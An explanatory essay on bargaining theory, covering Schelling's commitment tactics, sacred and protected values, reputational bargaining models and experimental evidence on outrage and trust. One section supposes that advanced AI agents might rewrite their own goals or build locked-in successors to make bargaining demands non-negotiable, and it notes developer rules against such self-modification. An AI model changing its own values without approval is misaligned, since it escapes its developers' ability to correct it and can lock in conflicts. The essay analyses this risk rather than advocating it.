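# Making Claims Non-Negotiable to Gain Bargaining Power: Sacred Values as a Commitment among Advanced AI Agents

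## What does it mean to make a claim non-negotiable on purpose?

Bargaining theory studies situations in which several possible deals would each suit every party better than no deal, but the parties disagree about which one to pick, as when a buyer and a seller haggle over a house or two states dispute a border. A party can sometimes do better by losing the ability to give ground. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation, until the members would depose anyone who came back with much less than $2 an hour. The employer then knows that the officials could not settle for $1.60 even if they wanted to.

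Another way to lose that ability is to hold the claim as sacred, as many people hold a burial ground, a friendship or the right to vote to be beyond price. People mostly get such values from their upbringing and community, and few could quickly adopt one because it would help in a negotiation. An advanced AI system might be able to, if it could rewrite its own goals or build a successor with different ones. A government or political movement might do the same through an AI system that it sends to bargain for it.

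### A bargain over 100 units

Suppose that two parties, A and B, have to divide 100 units of some future resource. They can split it any way they agree on. If they cannot agree they fight, the fight destroys most of the prize, and each comes away with 10 units. What each party gets when bargaining fails, including the costs of any conflict, is its no-deal outcome. (Negotiation researchers often speak of a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.)

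Any division that leaves both parties with more than 10 is better for both than failure, so A's share could lie anywhere between 10 and 90. This is the bargaining range. Schelling observed that the range alone doesn't determine where the parties will settle, because at every point at least one party would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. Since A and B are alike in every respect, an even split is the natural guess. We therefore assume that they settle on 50 each if neither has committed itself to a position.

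Now suppose A makes a commitment, an act that removes or penalises some of its own later options, so that B must plan around what remains. A binds itself to walk away from any deal that gives it less than 70 units. B can then accept 30 or end up with 10. If B cares only about its own units, it accepts the 30, and A has gained 20 units without offering anything in return. But if both parties bind themselves to demand 70, their demands exceed the 100 units available, and each ends up with 10.

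This depends on whether B believes A. A commitment is credible when the other side believes it because the party making it would in fact carry it out. Suppose that if A is bluffing and B holds out, A backs down and they split evenly. B gets 30 for certain by conceding. By holding out, it gets 50 if A is bluffing and 10 if A is not. So B does better on average by holding out whenever it thinks A is more likely than not to be bluffing. Schelling pointed out that true claims are easier to prove than false ones, so a party that wants the other side to believe it will not yield should find a way to make that true.

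### Sacred values and lexical priority

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods or trading it for them. A homeowner who gets a very low offer for the house may feel some irritation, but someone who gets an offer for his honour or for a religious relic is likely to feel outrage and may want to punish whoever made it. The philosopher Handfield (2019), in *The coevolution of sacred value and religion*, includes both this outrage and the absolute refusal to trade in the definition.

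A stricter notion is lexical priority, which one good has over another when no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only among words that share the first. Few human sacred values are fully lexical. Someone who ranked a shrine lexically above money would spend his whole fortune to cut the risk of its desecration from one in a billion to one in two billion. Handfield points out that real devotees presumably stop paying for extra protection well before that, and where they stop implies a price. Tetlock and colleagues likewise allow that people's choices may contradict what their community proclaims.

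An agent does not become a tougher bargainer just by caring more about what is at stake. Suppose A came to care about its units more than anything else. It would still prefer 50 units to 10, or even 11 to 10, and if bargaining failed it would now lose nearly all of what it values most. A would refuse to concede if it held a value that forbade conceding, whatever conceding might save. It would also refuse if it came to regard any share short of 70 as worthless, since it would then have nothing to lose by walking away. Human sacred values often take the form of prohibitions. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues report that the psychologists Baron and Spranca treat what they call protected values as rules about what one may and may not do.

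### Four things that A's announcement could mean

A tells B that 70 of the units are sacred to it. Very different facts could lie behind the announcement.

A may hold a sacred value sincerely, and have held it before there was anything to negotiate. Handfield cites the indigenous Australians who protested against tourists climbing Uluru. On his reading, they held that nobody should climb it at any price. They were not complaining that the compensation was too low. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, say that such values move people to act in ways "dissociated from prospects for success". A sincere holder may well get better terms, but only as a side effect.

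A may also be bluffing, at least in part. A pseudo-sacred value is one that its holder declares sacred but would trade for enough, or if the trade were described differently. In the example, A says 70 but would take 50. The holder need not be lying. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) distinguished the deliberate tactic from values that people honour under some conditions and give up under others. They had 212 business students negotiate a dispute between a lumber company and a tribe that held the forest sacred. Some students were told to think about their principles beforehand. Some believed they had a strong alternative if the talks failed, and others a weak one. Thinking about principles led to more impasses among pairs with strong alternatives but made no difference among pairs with weak ones. The researchers suggest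 that a negotiator with a poor alternative may see failure as a worse threat to the sacred thing than a concession would be, which is the trap described above.

Students lose little if they do badly in a classroom exercise, and it is not obvious how real stakes would change their behavior. *Conflict Management*, an article for practitioners from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, includes the guess that real negotiators would hold fast more often than these students did. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, argue that deference to sacred values must decline as stakes rise, since nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. Both could be right, because high stakes may strengthen a person's conviction while also increasing what they must give up to act on it. Resistance also depends on wording. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*,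 reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or as a tragic choice.

Some scholars go further and hold that every sacred value is pseudo-sacred. Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred* quotes the negotiation researcher Leigh Thompson as saying that, by the definition of a utility function, everyone has a price. I think that argument is too quick.

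A person whose choices fit an ordinary utility function would give up any claim for enough of something else. Someone with lexical priorities may have no such function but can still rank every option consistently.

Like a bluffer, A would at first gladly take 50, but it adopts a sacred value by changing itself so that it really will refuse to give up any of the 70. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan of work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, explicitly counts changes to an agent's own values as commitments. Such a change can win a better deal without leaving the agent better off. Schelling considered a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house because it stands near his business, and who moves the business so that he can truthfully say the house is worth only $16,000 to him. He gets the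 lower price but is no better off. An agent that adopts a sacred value therefore has to become unyielding about its 70 units while still benefiting from them. Afterwards its motives are those of a sincere believer, but B may still care a great deal about how it came to have them, because conceding to manufactured values encourages people to manufacture more.

Finally, A might want to concede but face a penalty that makes conceding worse than no deal. Schelling's buyer can bet a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away. In the 100-unit bargain, such a penalty has to be large. If A forfeits 40 units by accepting an even split, it keeps 10, the same as with no deal. To rule out every offer below 70, the forfeit must be 60. Even then, A could not credibly demand 85, since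 it would still accept 75 and keep 15 after the forfeit. Dutta (2024) similarly finds, in a formal bargaining model with costly concessions, that how firmly a player can commit depends on what it demands.

An external penalty doesn't change A's values, so A can still be released from the commitment. Schelling notes that the seller can seek out the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

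### What AI agents might do that people cannot

People can already do parts of this by swearing oaths and stirring up public opinion. But they cannot easily choose a value and hold it by the next day, or let others inspect their minds to confirm that they hold it.

An AI system with access to its own code or training process might do the first directly, by editing its goals, or indirectly, by designing a successor that has the goal from the start. For the second, DiGiovanni suggests that AIs could deploy subagents that must follow instructions open to audit. Such audits would help an agent that has truly bound itself and expose one that is bluffing. AIs may also be able to commit faster than people can, which creates a risk. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but can verify what the other has done only after a delay. Both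 may lock in the demand before they see that the two demands conflict. Schelling described the same accident between people who bargain by letter and whose pledges take effect on signing, but people can often find an excuse to back down, while a successor with a fixed demand may be unable to.

DiGiovanni says only that AIs "might" have these abilities. Developers may also restrict their use, and he considers a company that strictly prohibits its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If that rule held, the AI could not adopt a sacred value by itself, but humans could still give it one.

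That possibility matters because A and B may be AI systems acting on someone else's behalf. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) discusses nations, ideologies and individuals with differing values who compete for power, and any of these could send an AI delegate to negotiate. A state that trains its delegate to regard a province as untradeable has adopted a sacred value by proxy. The delegate holds the value sincerely, but the ministers would still trade the province for a good enough offer. For the state, this is closer to the house buyer's bet, and B will want to know whether the ministers can recall the delegate.

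The 100 units could likewise stand for many things, such as land, a market, or a share of political power. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents bargain over the values they will build into a far more capable successor, and one demands a half share while the other demands 80%. The largest version comes from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, in which Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill argue that the most likely route to a mostly great future is for people to agree partly on what is good and to trade or compromise over the rest. If such trades settle how much of the future each moral view gets to shape, a group that makes its claims sacred is trying to get a larger share.

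### Three questions

It is unclear whether the tactic is rational. A party that makes its claim sacred gives up an expected 50 for a chance at 70 and a risk of 10, and the odds depend on who the other party is and what it can see. It is also unclear whether an agent should want to change itself so that it no longer weighs its present goals as it does now.

The tactic may lead to settlement or to conflict. B may concede, but it may also refuse, either because it has already bound itself or out of anger. Schelling acknowledged that an enraged seller might withhold the house out of spite.

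If a commitment made through a bet goes wrong, the other party to the bet may agree to waive it. An agent that has truly made a value its own has nobody to ask for release, and may see no reason to ask.

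## Why can giving up options win a larger share?

Without a commitment, A and B can each hold out, hoping the other will give way. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling showed how one party can break this deadlock by giving up some of its options. If A can no longer accept less than 70, B gains nothing by waiting for A to lower its demand.

Schelling likened giving up options in a negotiation to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that one party to an accident may lose the power to prevent it before the other does. If a driver speeds up until he visibly cannot stop, the other driver has to yield to avoid a crash. Similarly, a negotiating party that commits itself leaves its opponent with the last chance to prevent an outcome neither wants.

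Schelling (1980) reprinted the essay in *The Strategy of Conflict* and argued in the opening chapter that it can be rational to wish for the power to suspend one's own rationality. He added that he had heard, though only at second hand, that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate value systems that make them harder to threaten with discipline. That would be very close to adopting a sacred value.

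### Bets, agents and reputations

The house buyer's $5,000 bet is less binding than it looks, because the seller can pay the third party to cancel it. If the house would otherwise sell for $16,000, the third party should accept even a small sum, since the bet pays him nothing at that price. Schelling argues that the forfeit only transfers money from one person to another, so if all three can talk to each other, the range of possible prices is as wide as it was before the bet. The buyer can guard against this by betting with so many people that it would cost too much to bring them all in. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such claims, and whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

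Another way to commit is to send an agent with fixed instructions. Suppose a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this can't hope to persuade the agent to pay more. Schelling thought the US executive branch gains the same advantage when it negotiates under a law that Congress clearly won't have time to change. An agent's own motives can also help. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has to think about its reputation in later accidents.

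A bargainer can also commit through reputation, without using an agent. A buyer may insist so publicly that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house that the prestige he would lose by backing down is worth more to him than the house. In the 100-unit bargain, if A accepts a fight and gets 10 units when it could have had 50, it loses 40. If a reputation for firmness would bring it 20 extra units in every later bargain, A needs three such bargains to come out ahead. So a union that deals with many plants can stake its reputation in a way that an employer with one plant and one union cannot.

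This device works only if an audience can see both the original demand and the final outcome. An opponent can weaken it by insisting on secret talks, or by making the outcome hard to compare with the demand. In a wage dispute, for example, the employer might offer fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly rate.

### Four conditions

These devices work only if the commitment binds A, B learns of it, B has not already committed itself, and A's demand leaves B better off than no deal. If any of these conditions fails, A will usually do no better than the even split it could have had without the commitment, and it may do much worse.

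Suppose A promises to pay a third party, C, 60 units if A accepts less than 70. If B can easily reach C, the promise does not bind A for long. B offers C one unit to cancel it and warns that B will otherwise accept 30, which would leave C with nothing. C cancels the promise, and A and B split the prize evenly, so A gains nothing from its promise and B keeps 49 after paying C.

Suppose that A really has bound itself, but B doesn't know it. B insists on 50 and waits for A to give in. A cannot, so each gets 10 unless B learns of the commitment in time. Schelling called a commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" if the other side cannot see and understand it.

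Timing matters because B can use the same tactic. If B has already bound itself to take at least 60, A's best reply is to accept 40. If A then binds itself to 70, or if both make these commitments at the same moment, each gets 10. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. In that culture, whoever first attaches the words to an offer wins. If the words bind only the members of a cult, and everyone knows who belongs to it, the members have an advantage over outsiders. An AI agent that could adopt a sacred value and prove that it had done so would be in the same position as a cult member bargaining with outsiders.

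A can also ask for too much. If it binds itself to 95, B would get 5 by agreeing and 10 by refusing, so B refuses and A also gets only 10. The most A can get is a little under 90, and to find that limit A has to know what B would get without a deal. If B is better armed than A realises and would get 35 from a fight, A's demand for 70 fails, although A thought it was offering B 20 units more than a fight would.

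### When B cannot tell whether A is bluffing

Schelling observed that usually neither side is sure how strong a commitment is. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes what happens when A and B each know only that there is some chance the other will never yield.

In their model, an obstinate party always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that large and refuses every other. A flexible party would rather concede than never reach a deal. But its opponent can't tell which type it is, so it can make the same demand as an obstinate party and hold out for a while. Delay hurts both, and each waits for the other to give in. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

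A flexible party avoids offering a compromise because the offer would reveal its flexibility, since an obstinate party would never make one. Once A has shown that it is flexible, B can go on pretending to be obstinate, and A has little reason to hold out against an opponent that may never yield. Building on earlier work by the game theorist Myerson, Abreu and Gul prove that when the parties can make offers frequently, showing flexibility amounts to conceding. The result therefore does not depend on who speaks first or how often each side makes offers once both have stated their opening demands.

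How quickly do flexible parties give in? Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of work in this tradition, give the formula in its simplest form:

λ = r(1 − b) / (a + b − 1)

Here λ is the rate at which B concedes, meaning the chance per month that B gives in if it hasn't already. A and B demand shares a and b of the prize, which add up to more than 1. A's discount rate, r, is the fraction of a deal's value that A loses with each month of delay. Swapping a with b and using B's discount rate gives the rate at which A concedes.

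The formula comes from comparing what A loses and gains by waiting another month. If A conceded now it would get 1 − b, so it loses r(1 − b) by waiting a month. With probability λ, B gives in during that month and A gets a instead of 1 − b, a gain of a + b − 1. A would wait if λ times the gain were larger than the loss and concede at once if it were smaller, so A is willing to do either only when the two are equal.

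In the 100-unit bargain, each party is sure of 10 units, which leaves 80 in dispute. A demand for 70 is therefore a demand for 60 of those 80, or a share of 0.75. If both parties demand 70 and each loses 10% of a deal's value per month of delay, λ is 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.05, so each party has about a 5% chance per month of giving in.

The longer a party holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate, since many flexible parties would have given in by then. If z is the initial chance that a party is obstinate, the other side becomes certain of it after ln(1/z)/λ months, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a 10% initial chance, that takes about 46 months. By then every flexible party has conceded, so if both are still holding out, they will never agree.

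A flexible party is willing to concede at the start and take 30, so 30 is also what it can expect from waiting. Two flexible parties together therefore expect 60 of the 100 units, and the other 40 are lost to delay. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show what changes if B asks for less or if A is more credible. The last two columns give the units that a flexible party can expect.

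| A demands | B demands | Chance A is obstinate | Chance B is obstinate | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 10% | 10% | 30 | 30 |
| 70 | 50 | 10% | 10% | 50 | 44 |
| 70 | 70 | 50% | 10% | 62 | 30 |

In the second row, B asks for only half. A now has more to lose by waiting, so B has to concede at a faster rate, 20% a month, to keep A willing to wait. B's continued refusal therefore becomes convincing sooner, after about 12 months compared with 23 for A. Because A's refusal would take longer to become convincing, a flexible A gives in immediately about 76% of the time. A party is stronger in this sense if it demands less or is more patient.

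Abreu and Gul also find that as obstinacy becomes very rare on both sides, the delay disappears and the parties divide the disputed units according to their patience, provided there are obstinate types with many different demands to imitate. Two equally patient parties get 50 each, as they would have if nobody had pretended to be obstinate. If A loses 5% a month from delay and B loses 10%, A gets about 63.

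The third row matters most for an agent considering a sacred value. If B comes to think that A is as likely to be obstinate as not, a flexible B concedes at the start nearly nine times out of ten, and A's expected share rises from 30 to 62. This gain comes from B's belief. Given that belief, a truly obstinate A does slightly worse than one that is only pretending, because the pretender can still give in if B turns out to be obstinate too. Within this model, A has a reason to bind itself only if B can see evidence that it has.

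The model also assumes that the obstinate party's demand is fixed from outside, whereas an agent that adopts a sacred value can choose which claim to make sacred. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) studies stubborn parties that choose their opening demand and then cannot retreat from it. One example is Theresa May, who publicly set "red lines" for Brexit, such as leaving the single market, and would have faced severe consequences in Parliament and in her party for crossing them. Sanktjohanser finds that when stubbornness is rare, almost any result is possible, because so much depends on what each side would infer from an unexpected demand. When it is common, the parties either agree immediately or make such extreme demands that they wait a very long time and end up with almost nothing. She thinks stubbornness is not rare in practice, and notes that a significant share of negotiations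 on eBay's Best Offer platform end without a deal after a delay.

If many AI agents could easily adopt sacred values, their situation would be closer to the second case than to the first. The tactic could then lose value as it spread, although Sanktjohanser's model has only two parties, and neither chooses whether to become stubborn.

### Why a principle holds better than a number

Schelling argued that a convincing commitment usually has to rest on some principle. It is hard to believe that a union will strike rather than accept a cent less than $2.07½ an hour, because nothing distinguishes that figure from $2.02¼. Round numbers are a little more convincing. But if the union insists that wages must rise with the cost of living, and that works out to $2.07½, then accepting less means abandoning the rule. Similarly, A would find it easier to hold out for a river valley worth 70 units than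 for 70 units as such. B can always ask A to settle for 69 units, but it is harder to ask A to give up a small part of "no foreign rule in the valley".

A party can also strengthen its position by basing its demand on a principle that it would damage by conceding. Schelling's example is a government that has long refused to recognise regimes imposed by force. If it bases its current demand on that policy, conceding would discredit the policy everywhere else it applies. The other side may then believe that the government would rather let the negotiations fail than concede.

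However, a principle gives this protection only until its holder visibly gives it up. Schelling warned that a concession can expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the opponent sceptical of any new one. A party that declares too many things sacred is much more likely to make such a concession.

Suppose the 100 units are ten provinces worth 10 units each. If A declares seven sacred, B can take the other three, and both are better off than they would be after a fight. If A declares all ten sacred, it has to give up at least two to make any deal worthwhile for B. Unless A can find a reading of its principles that allows the exception, B learns that A calls provinces sacred without meaning it. B then has good reason to hold out for more, including provinces A would have fought for.

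Principles can also lose their bargaining power when too many parties claim them. In Abreu and Gul's model, the more often flexible parties make a certain demand, the weaker the evidence that someone making it is obstinate. Suppose 5% of parties hold a principle they will never give up. Every claim to hold it is genuine if nobody else makes one, but only about one in ten is genuine if half of the other parties do.

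## Do people's sacred values work as bargaining signals?

People's anger when someone tries to buy what they hold sacred may help convince an opponent that their claim is genuine. Handfield asks why people would have evolved to react this way when a polite refusal seems to take less effort. He suggests that outrage may deter rivals from taking what they cannot buy (deterrence), recruit bystanders (coalition), or reassure partners (assurance). Deterrence and coalition could help someone get more out of an opponent, whereas assurance instead helps people find others to work with.

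### Outrage as a warning to thieves

Handfield begins with trade in a world where nobody reliably enforces property rights. A woman who wants an object x can offer its owner another object, y, or try to steal x. If the objects are worth V(x) and V(y) to her, the trade is worth V(x) − V(y). Theft is worth pV(x) − c, where p is the chance that it succeeds and c is the loss she expects from retaliation and conflict.

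Suppose x is worth 10 to her, y is worth 8, a theft would succeed half the time, and c is 4. The trade is worth 2 and theft is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, so she offers to trade. The owner politely refuses. She was unsure what x was worth, and his refusal suggests that it is worth more than she thought. If she raises her estimate to 14, theft is worth 0.5 × 14 − 4 = 3, so his polite refusal has made theft more attractive to her.

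Now suppose he flies into a rage at the offer. She concludes that he would retaliate fiercely and raises her estimate of c to 8. Theft is then worth −1 to her, so she doesn't steal. Any c above 7 would have deterred her.

Outrage could also help an owner who was secretly willing to sell. If the buyer values the object at 14 and stealing it is worth 3 to her, she will pay less than 11. If the owner's anger makes theft not worthwhile, she will pay almost 14. The anger worsens her outcome without a deal, whereas the house buyer's bet in Schelling's essay changed what he himself would accept. Similarly, if A's anger convinced B that a fight would leave B with 5 of the 100 units instead of 10, A could demand nearly 95. But an owner who truly holds the object sacred won't sell, so he gains safer possession rather than a higher price.

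The mechanism fits claims to land especially well, since people both trade and seize land. Handfield also cites a finding by Sheikh, Ginges and Atran that people perceive past and future events as closer in time when those events are central to their sacred values. This could make them more patient, which helps people win drawn-out conflicts, as in Abreu and Gul's model. Handfield notes that researchers had not shown that the effect changes decisions. *The Devoted Actor* (Atran 2016) concludes from studies of violent conflicts that unconditional commitment lets weak groups hold out against much stronger ones.

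### Why anyone would believe the anger

The model assumes the buyer believes the owner would retaliate. But retaliation usually has downsides for the owner and may not bring the object back. An owner who thought it through after the theft might decide not to retaliate, and a thief who foresaw this would expect c to be small.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions solve this problem by committing people to actions without their having to decide to commit. Angry owners retaliate even when doing so leaves them worse off, much as someone in love stays with a partner when a more suitable one comes along. If other people can see the emotion and it is hard to fake, they will take it into account.

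Frank's argument requires that the emotion last and that cheats be unable to copy its outward signs. On the first point, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, report the criticism that people could evolve to be in love today and defect tomorrow. On the second, they cite evidence that emotions related to love are visible and hard to fake, and that people rely on them when deciding whether to cooperate, though they add that this remains to be shown for love itself. But *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that people failed to spot those who would go on to cheat. Small talk gives people little occasion for strong feeling, so this result may apply less to outrage over a desecrated grave.

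### Recruiting bystanders

The outcome of a dispute often depends on who sides with whom, and once that is clear the weaker side may give in without a fight. Handfield draws on DeScioli and Kurzban here. If bystanders always back the stronger party, bullies win every dispute. If they back whoever is likely to return the favour, everyone has to keep watching for shifting alliances. A shared rule for identifying the wrongdoer lets all the bystanders choose the same side. Such a rule works best if it forbids clearly defined acts and allows no exceptions, because people can then agree on who broke it without a long inquiry.

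Handfield suggests that outrage signals a readiness to punish and so encourages others to join in. He predicts that people will show the most outrage over norms that their community still disputes. People don't need to express outrage at murder, for example, because everyone already expects the community to act against a murderer.

A party with allies can gain bargaining power even over an opponent unmoved by its values. In the theft example, suppose the owner's neighbours help him, cutting the thief's chance of success from a half to a quarter. Theft is then worth 0.25 × 14 − 4 = −0.5 to the thief, even if retaliation harms the thief no more than before.

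But a sacred value works as a bargaining signal only if the audience cares about it. Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 of them as clear libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxist socialists. These students judged ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and purchases that most Americans consider taboo, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Outrage averaged 4.48 out of 7 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. The libertarians, of whom there were only 12, hardly reacted to either kind, so someone who declared human organs sacred would have found few allies among them.

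The researchers also asked the students whether they would volunteer for a campaign against legalising the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before judging the purchases and half afterwards. Liberals who answered before averaged 4.35 and those who answered after averaged 5.68, while the averages for conservatives were 4.48 and 5.46. So thinking about taboo trades made mainstream students more willing to join a cause. This gives some support to the coalition mechanism, but the students only stated an intention, and they were responding to the trades themselves, whereas Handfield's bystanders respond to somebody else's outrage.

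### Reassuring partners

Handfield introduces assurance with the example of two hunters who can catch a stag together, or a hare each alone. Each prefers the stag but worries that the other will go after a hare. If one of them burns the net he uses for hares, the other can trust him, because he loses nothing by burning it if he intends to hunt stag, and a great deal if he doesn't. Burning the net removes an option, as A's pledge to walk away from anything below 70 units does, but unlike the pledge, it makes the other party better off.

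Handfield admits that refusing to do something is a poorer signal than burning a net, because others can't easily see a refusal and a person can later break the rule in secret. He suggests that religious groups instead set requirements, such as diets or distinctive dress, that are easy for a devoted member but hard for anyone who wants a social life elsewhere. The rules are absolute because rules without exceptions are easier to enforce. Members may then add outrage to prove their zeal. Outrage would be easy to fake, except that people judge hypocrites very harshly.

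*Cooperate without looking* offers another reason to trust people who refuse to consider a trade-off. Hoffman and colleagues observe that we like a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and are warier of one who first asks how long it is. They model this with an "envelope game". In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope stating how much she would gain by letting the second player down. She chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or defects. The second player sees whether she looked and what she did, then continues or ends the relationship.

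Suppose cooperating earns her 1 unit a round, and there is a 90% chance of another round whenever he continues. A lasting relationship is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 units to her. Four envelopes in five contain a temptation of 2 units, and the rest contain 30. If she looks and finds 30, she will take it, because the relationship is worth only 10. He gains 1 unit when she cooperates and loses 5 when she defects. If she cooperates only when temptation is low, he loses 0.2 units a round on average, so he would rather have no relationship.

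If she never looks, she faces only the average temptation, which is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 units. This is less than 10, so she does better to keep cooperating, as long as he would leave if he saw her look. In general, not looking makes the difference when

average temptation ≤ a / (1 − w) < largest temptation

where a is what she earns per round by cooperating and w is the chance of another round. When the relationship is worth more than even the largest temptation, he has no reason to mind if she looks.

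Mistrust can also sustain itself, because a player who expects betrayal leaves at once, so the other player gains nothing by being loyal. The researchers simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from many random mixtures of strategies. The populations settled into mistrust, cooperation without looking, or cooperation where looking made no difference, depending on the payoffs and the starting point. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) presents a similar model that does not need repeated rounds.

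Both players gain from this arrangement. She earns his trust by passing up the occasional 30 units, and she doesn't get a larger share at his expense. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people treat some things as sacred for this reason. Someone who works out what she could get for her child has shown that she might sell, even if she decides against it, and others will hesitate to leave their own children with her.

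Hoffman and colleagues assume in their model that a person cannot look secretly. They think this is realistic because people reveal that they looked by asking questions or hesitating. They also predict that taboos will arise where temptation is rare but large and betrayal does serious harm, but they say this still has to be shown.

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models people who can give up 0.5 units to provide others with 0.75. One time in five, a person faces hardship and would have to give up 2 units instead. Under a flexible norm, people who seem to be in hardship may opt out and keep their reputations, so cheats can fake hardship. Under a rigid norm, anyone who fails to contribute loses trust, so some people in hardship will give up 2 units to provide others with 0.75. When people are fairly impatient and excuses are hard to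 check, only the rigid norm keeps cooperation going.

They predict flexible rules among friends and relatives, although friendship and family are among the things people most often hold sacred. Both may be true, since a friend can forgive a missed favour and still be appalled if someone puts a price on the friendship.

### Do observers trust people who refuse to calculate?

Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge a hospital director who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or use the money for other hospital needs. Different participants read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, or that he made it only after long thought, and that he did or did not save the boy. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage against him averaged 1.51 when he saved the boy quickly and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought. It was highest, at 5.71, when he thought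 for a long time and did not save the boy.

Other participants read a version in which Robert had only one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another boy. They were less outraged when he thought for a long time (an average of 3.18) than when he chose quickly (4.37). So people objected to his weighing a child's life against money, not to deliberation in general.

This fits Hoffman and colleagues' model, in which looking damages trust even if the person then does the right thing. Participants rated how wrong the decision was, whether Robert should lose his job or be punished, and whether they would end a friendship with him. Ending the friendship resembles the second player's choice to end the interaction in the envelope game, but the study didn't test trust directly, because participants didn't have to risk anything on Robert's reliability.

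Other experiments come closer. Hoffman and colleagues describe one by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro in which people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet immediately than of someone who hesitated first. In another, by Lin and Ong, participants cooperated more with people who had helped a third party while believing that nobody could repay them. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* that people do use such behaviour as a signal. None of this evidence involves an opponent who wants something the uncalculating person refuses to give up.

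### Do sacred claims earn better terms?

Handfield planned to test this in the laboratory. *Divide and conquer*, a 2018 article in his university's Monash Lens, describes a first experiment in which students would either profess their sacred values or "sell out", then bargain or cooperate with others. The researchers would see whether those who had stood by their values got better treatment. Handfield hoped to tell the mechanisms apart by varying both the values and the games. If deterrence is at work, opponents should make better offers to students who refused to sell out, and if assurance is at work, partners should trust them more. The article describes only the plan, and published results are hard to find. Handfield does say in the article that presenting a tough face often prolongs a conflict.

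The negotiation over a sacred forest run by Tenbrunsel and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. Among pairs of students with strong alternatives to a deal, who could most easily stand on principle, a focus on sacred issues led to more impasses, lower joint outcomes and worse opinions of the opponent. Joint outcomes add the two sides' results together, so they can't show whether a principled negotiator took a bigger share of any deal.

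### How easily do protected values yield?

Sacred claims may also be less firm than they sound. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments on protected values, which people say they would not give up for any benefit. In the first, 50 students heard about 13 practices, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or dumping trash in a river. In 57% of cases, they said the practice was unacceptable however great the benefits. When asked to think again, they could come up with a benefit that might justify the practice in about half of those cases, but they changed only about 10% of their original refusals.

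In the fourth experiment, 63 people answered questions about eight such practices, and the researchers asked some of them to imagine benefits that would justify all or half of the practices. Those challenged on half initially called 48% of the challenged practices unacceptable no matter how large the benefits, and this share fell to 34% after the challenge. The share for the unchallenged practices, which served as a control, went from 46% to 47%. In the third experiment, which offered more ways to qualify an answer, the overall share fell only from 57% to 54%, a change that was not statistically significant. Asking people to think of exceptions therefore weakens some protected values but leaves most in place.

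The size of the risk has a stronger effect. The sixth experiment asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. Some answered that a given harm would be acceptable only if it didn't happen at all, or not even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of that harm was one in ten million, they approved the wheat in 43% of cases, compared with about 8% when the chance was one in ten.

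Choices like these can put a figure on the implicit price that Handfield noticed. Suppose a guardian pays $1,000 to cut the yearly chance that someone desecrates a shrine from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, but won't pay another $1,000 to halve it again. The first payment implies that avoiding the desecration is worth at least $10 million to him, and the refusal implies it is worth less than $20 million. An opponent could exploit this by asking permission for a road that puts the shrine at slight risk, and then for another, instead of offering to buy the shrine, which would cause outrage. Baron and Leshner point out that applying a policy many times turns a small probability of loss into a near certainty.

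People may round very small risks down to zero, in which case their choices would not reveal a price. To check this, the seventh experiment varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125, as well as its probability. People with protected values were as sensitive to the amount as people without them, which rounding doesn't explain. Handfield still thinks outright desecration is the most revealing case, because the distinctive refusal appears there. Both small risks and outright desecration matter to a bargainer, because the other side chooses what to propose.

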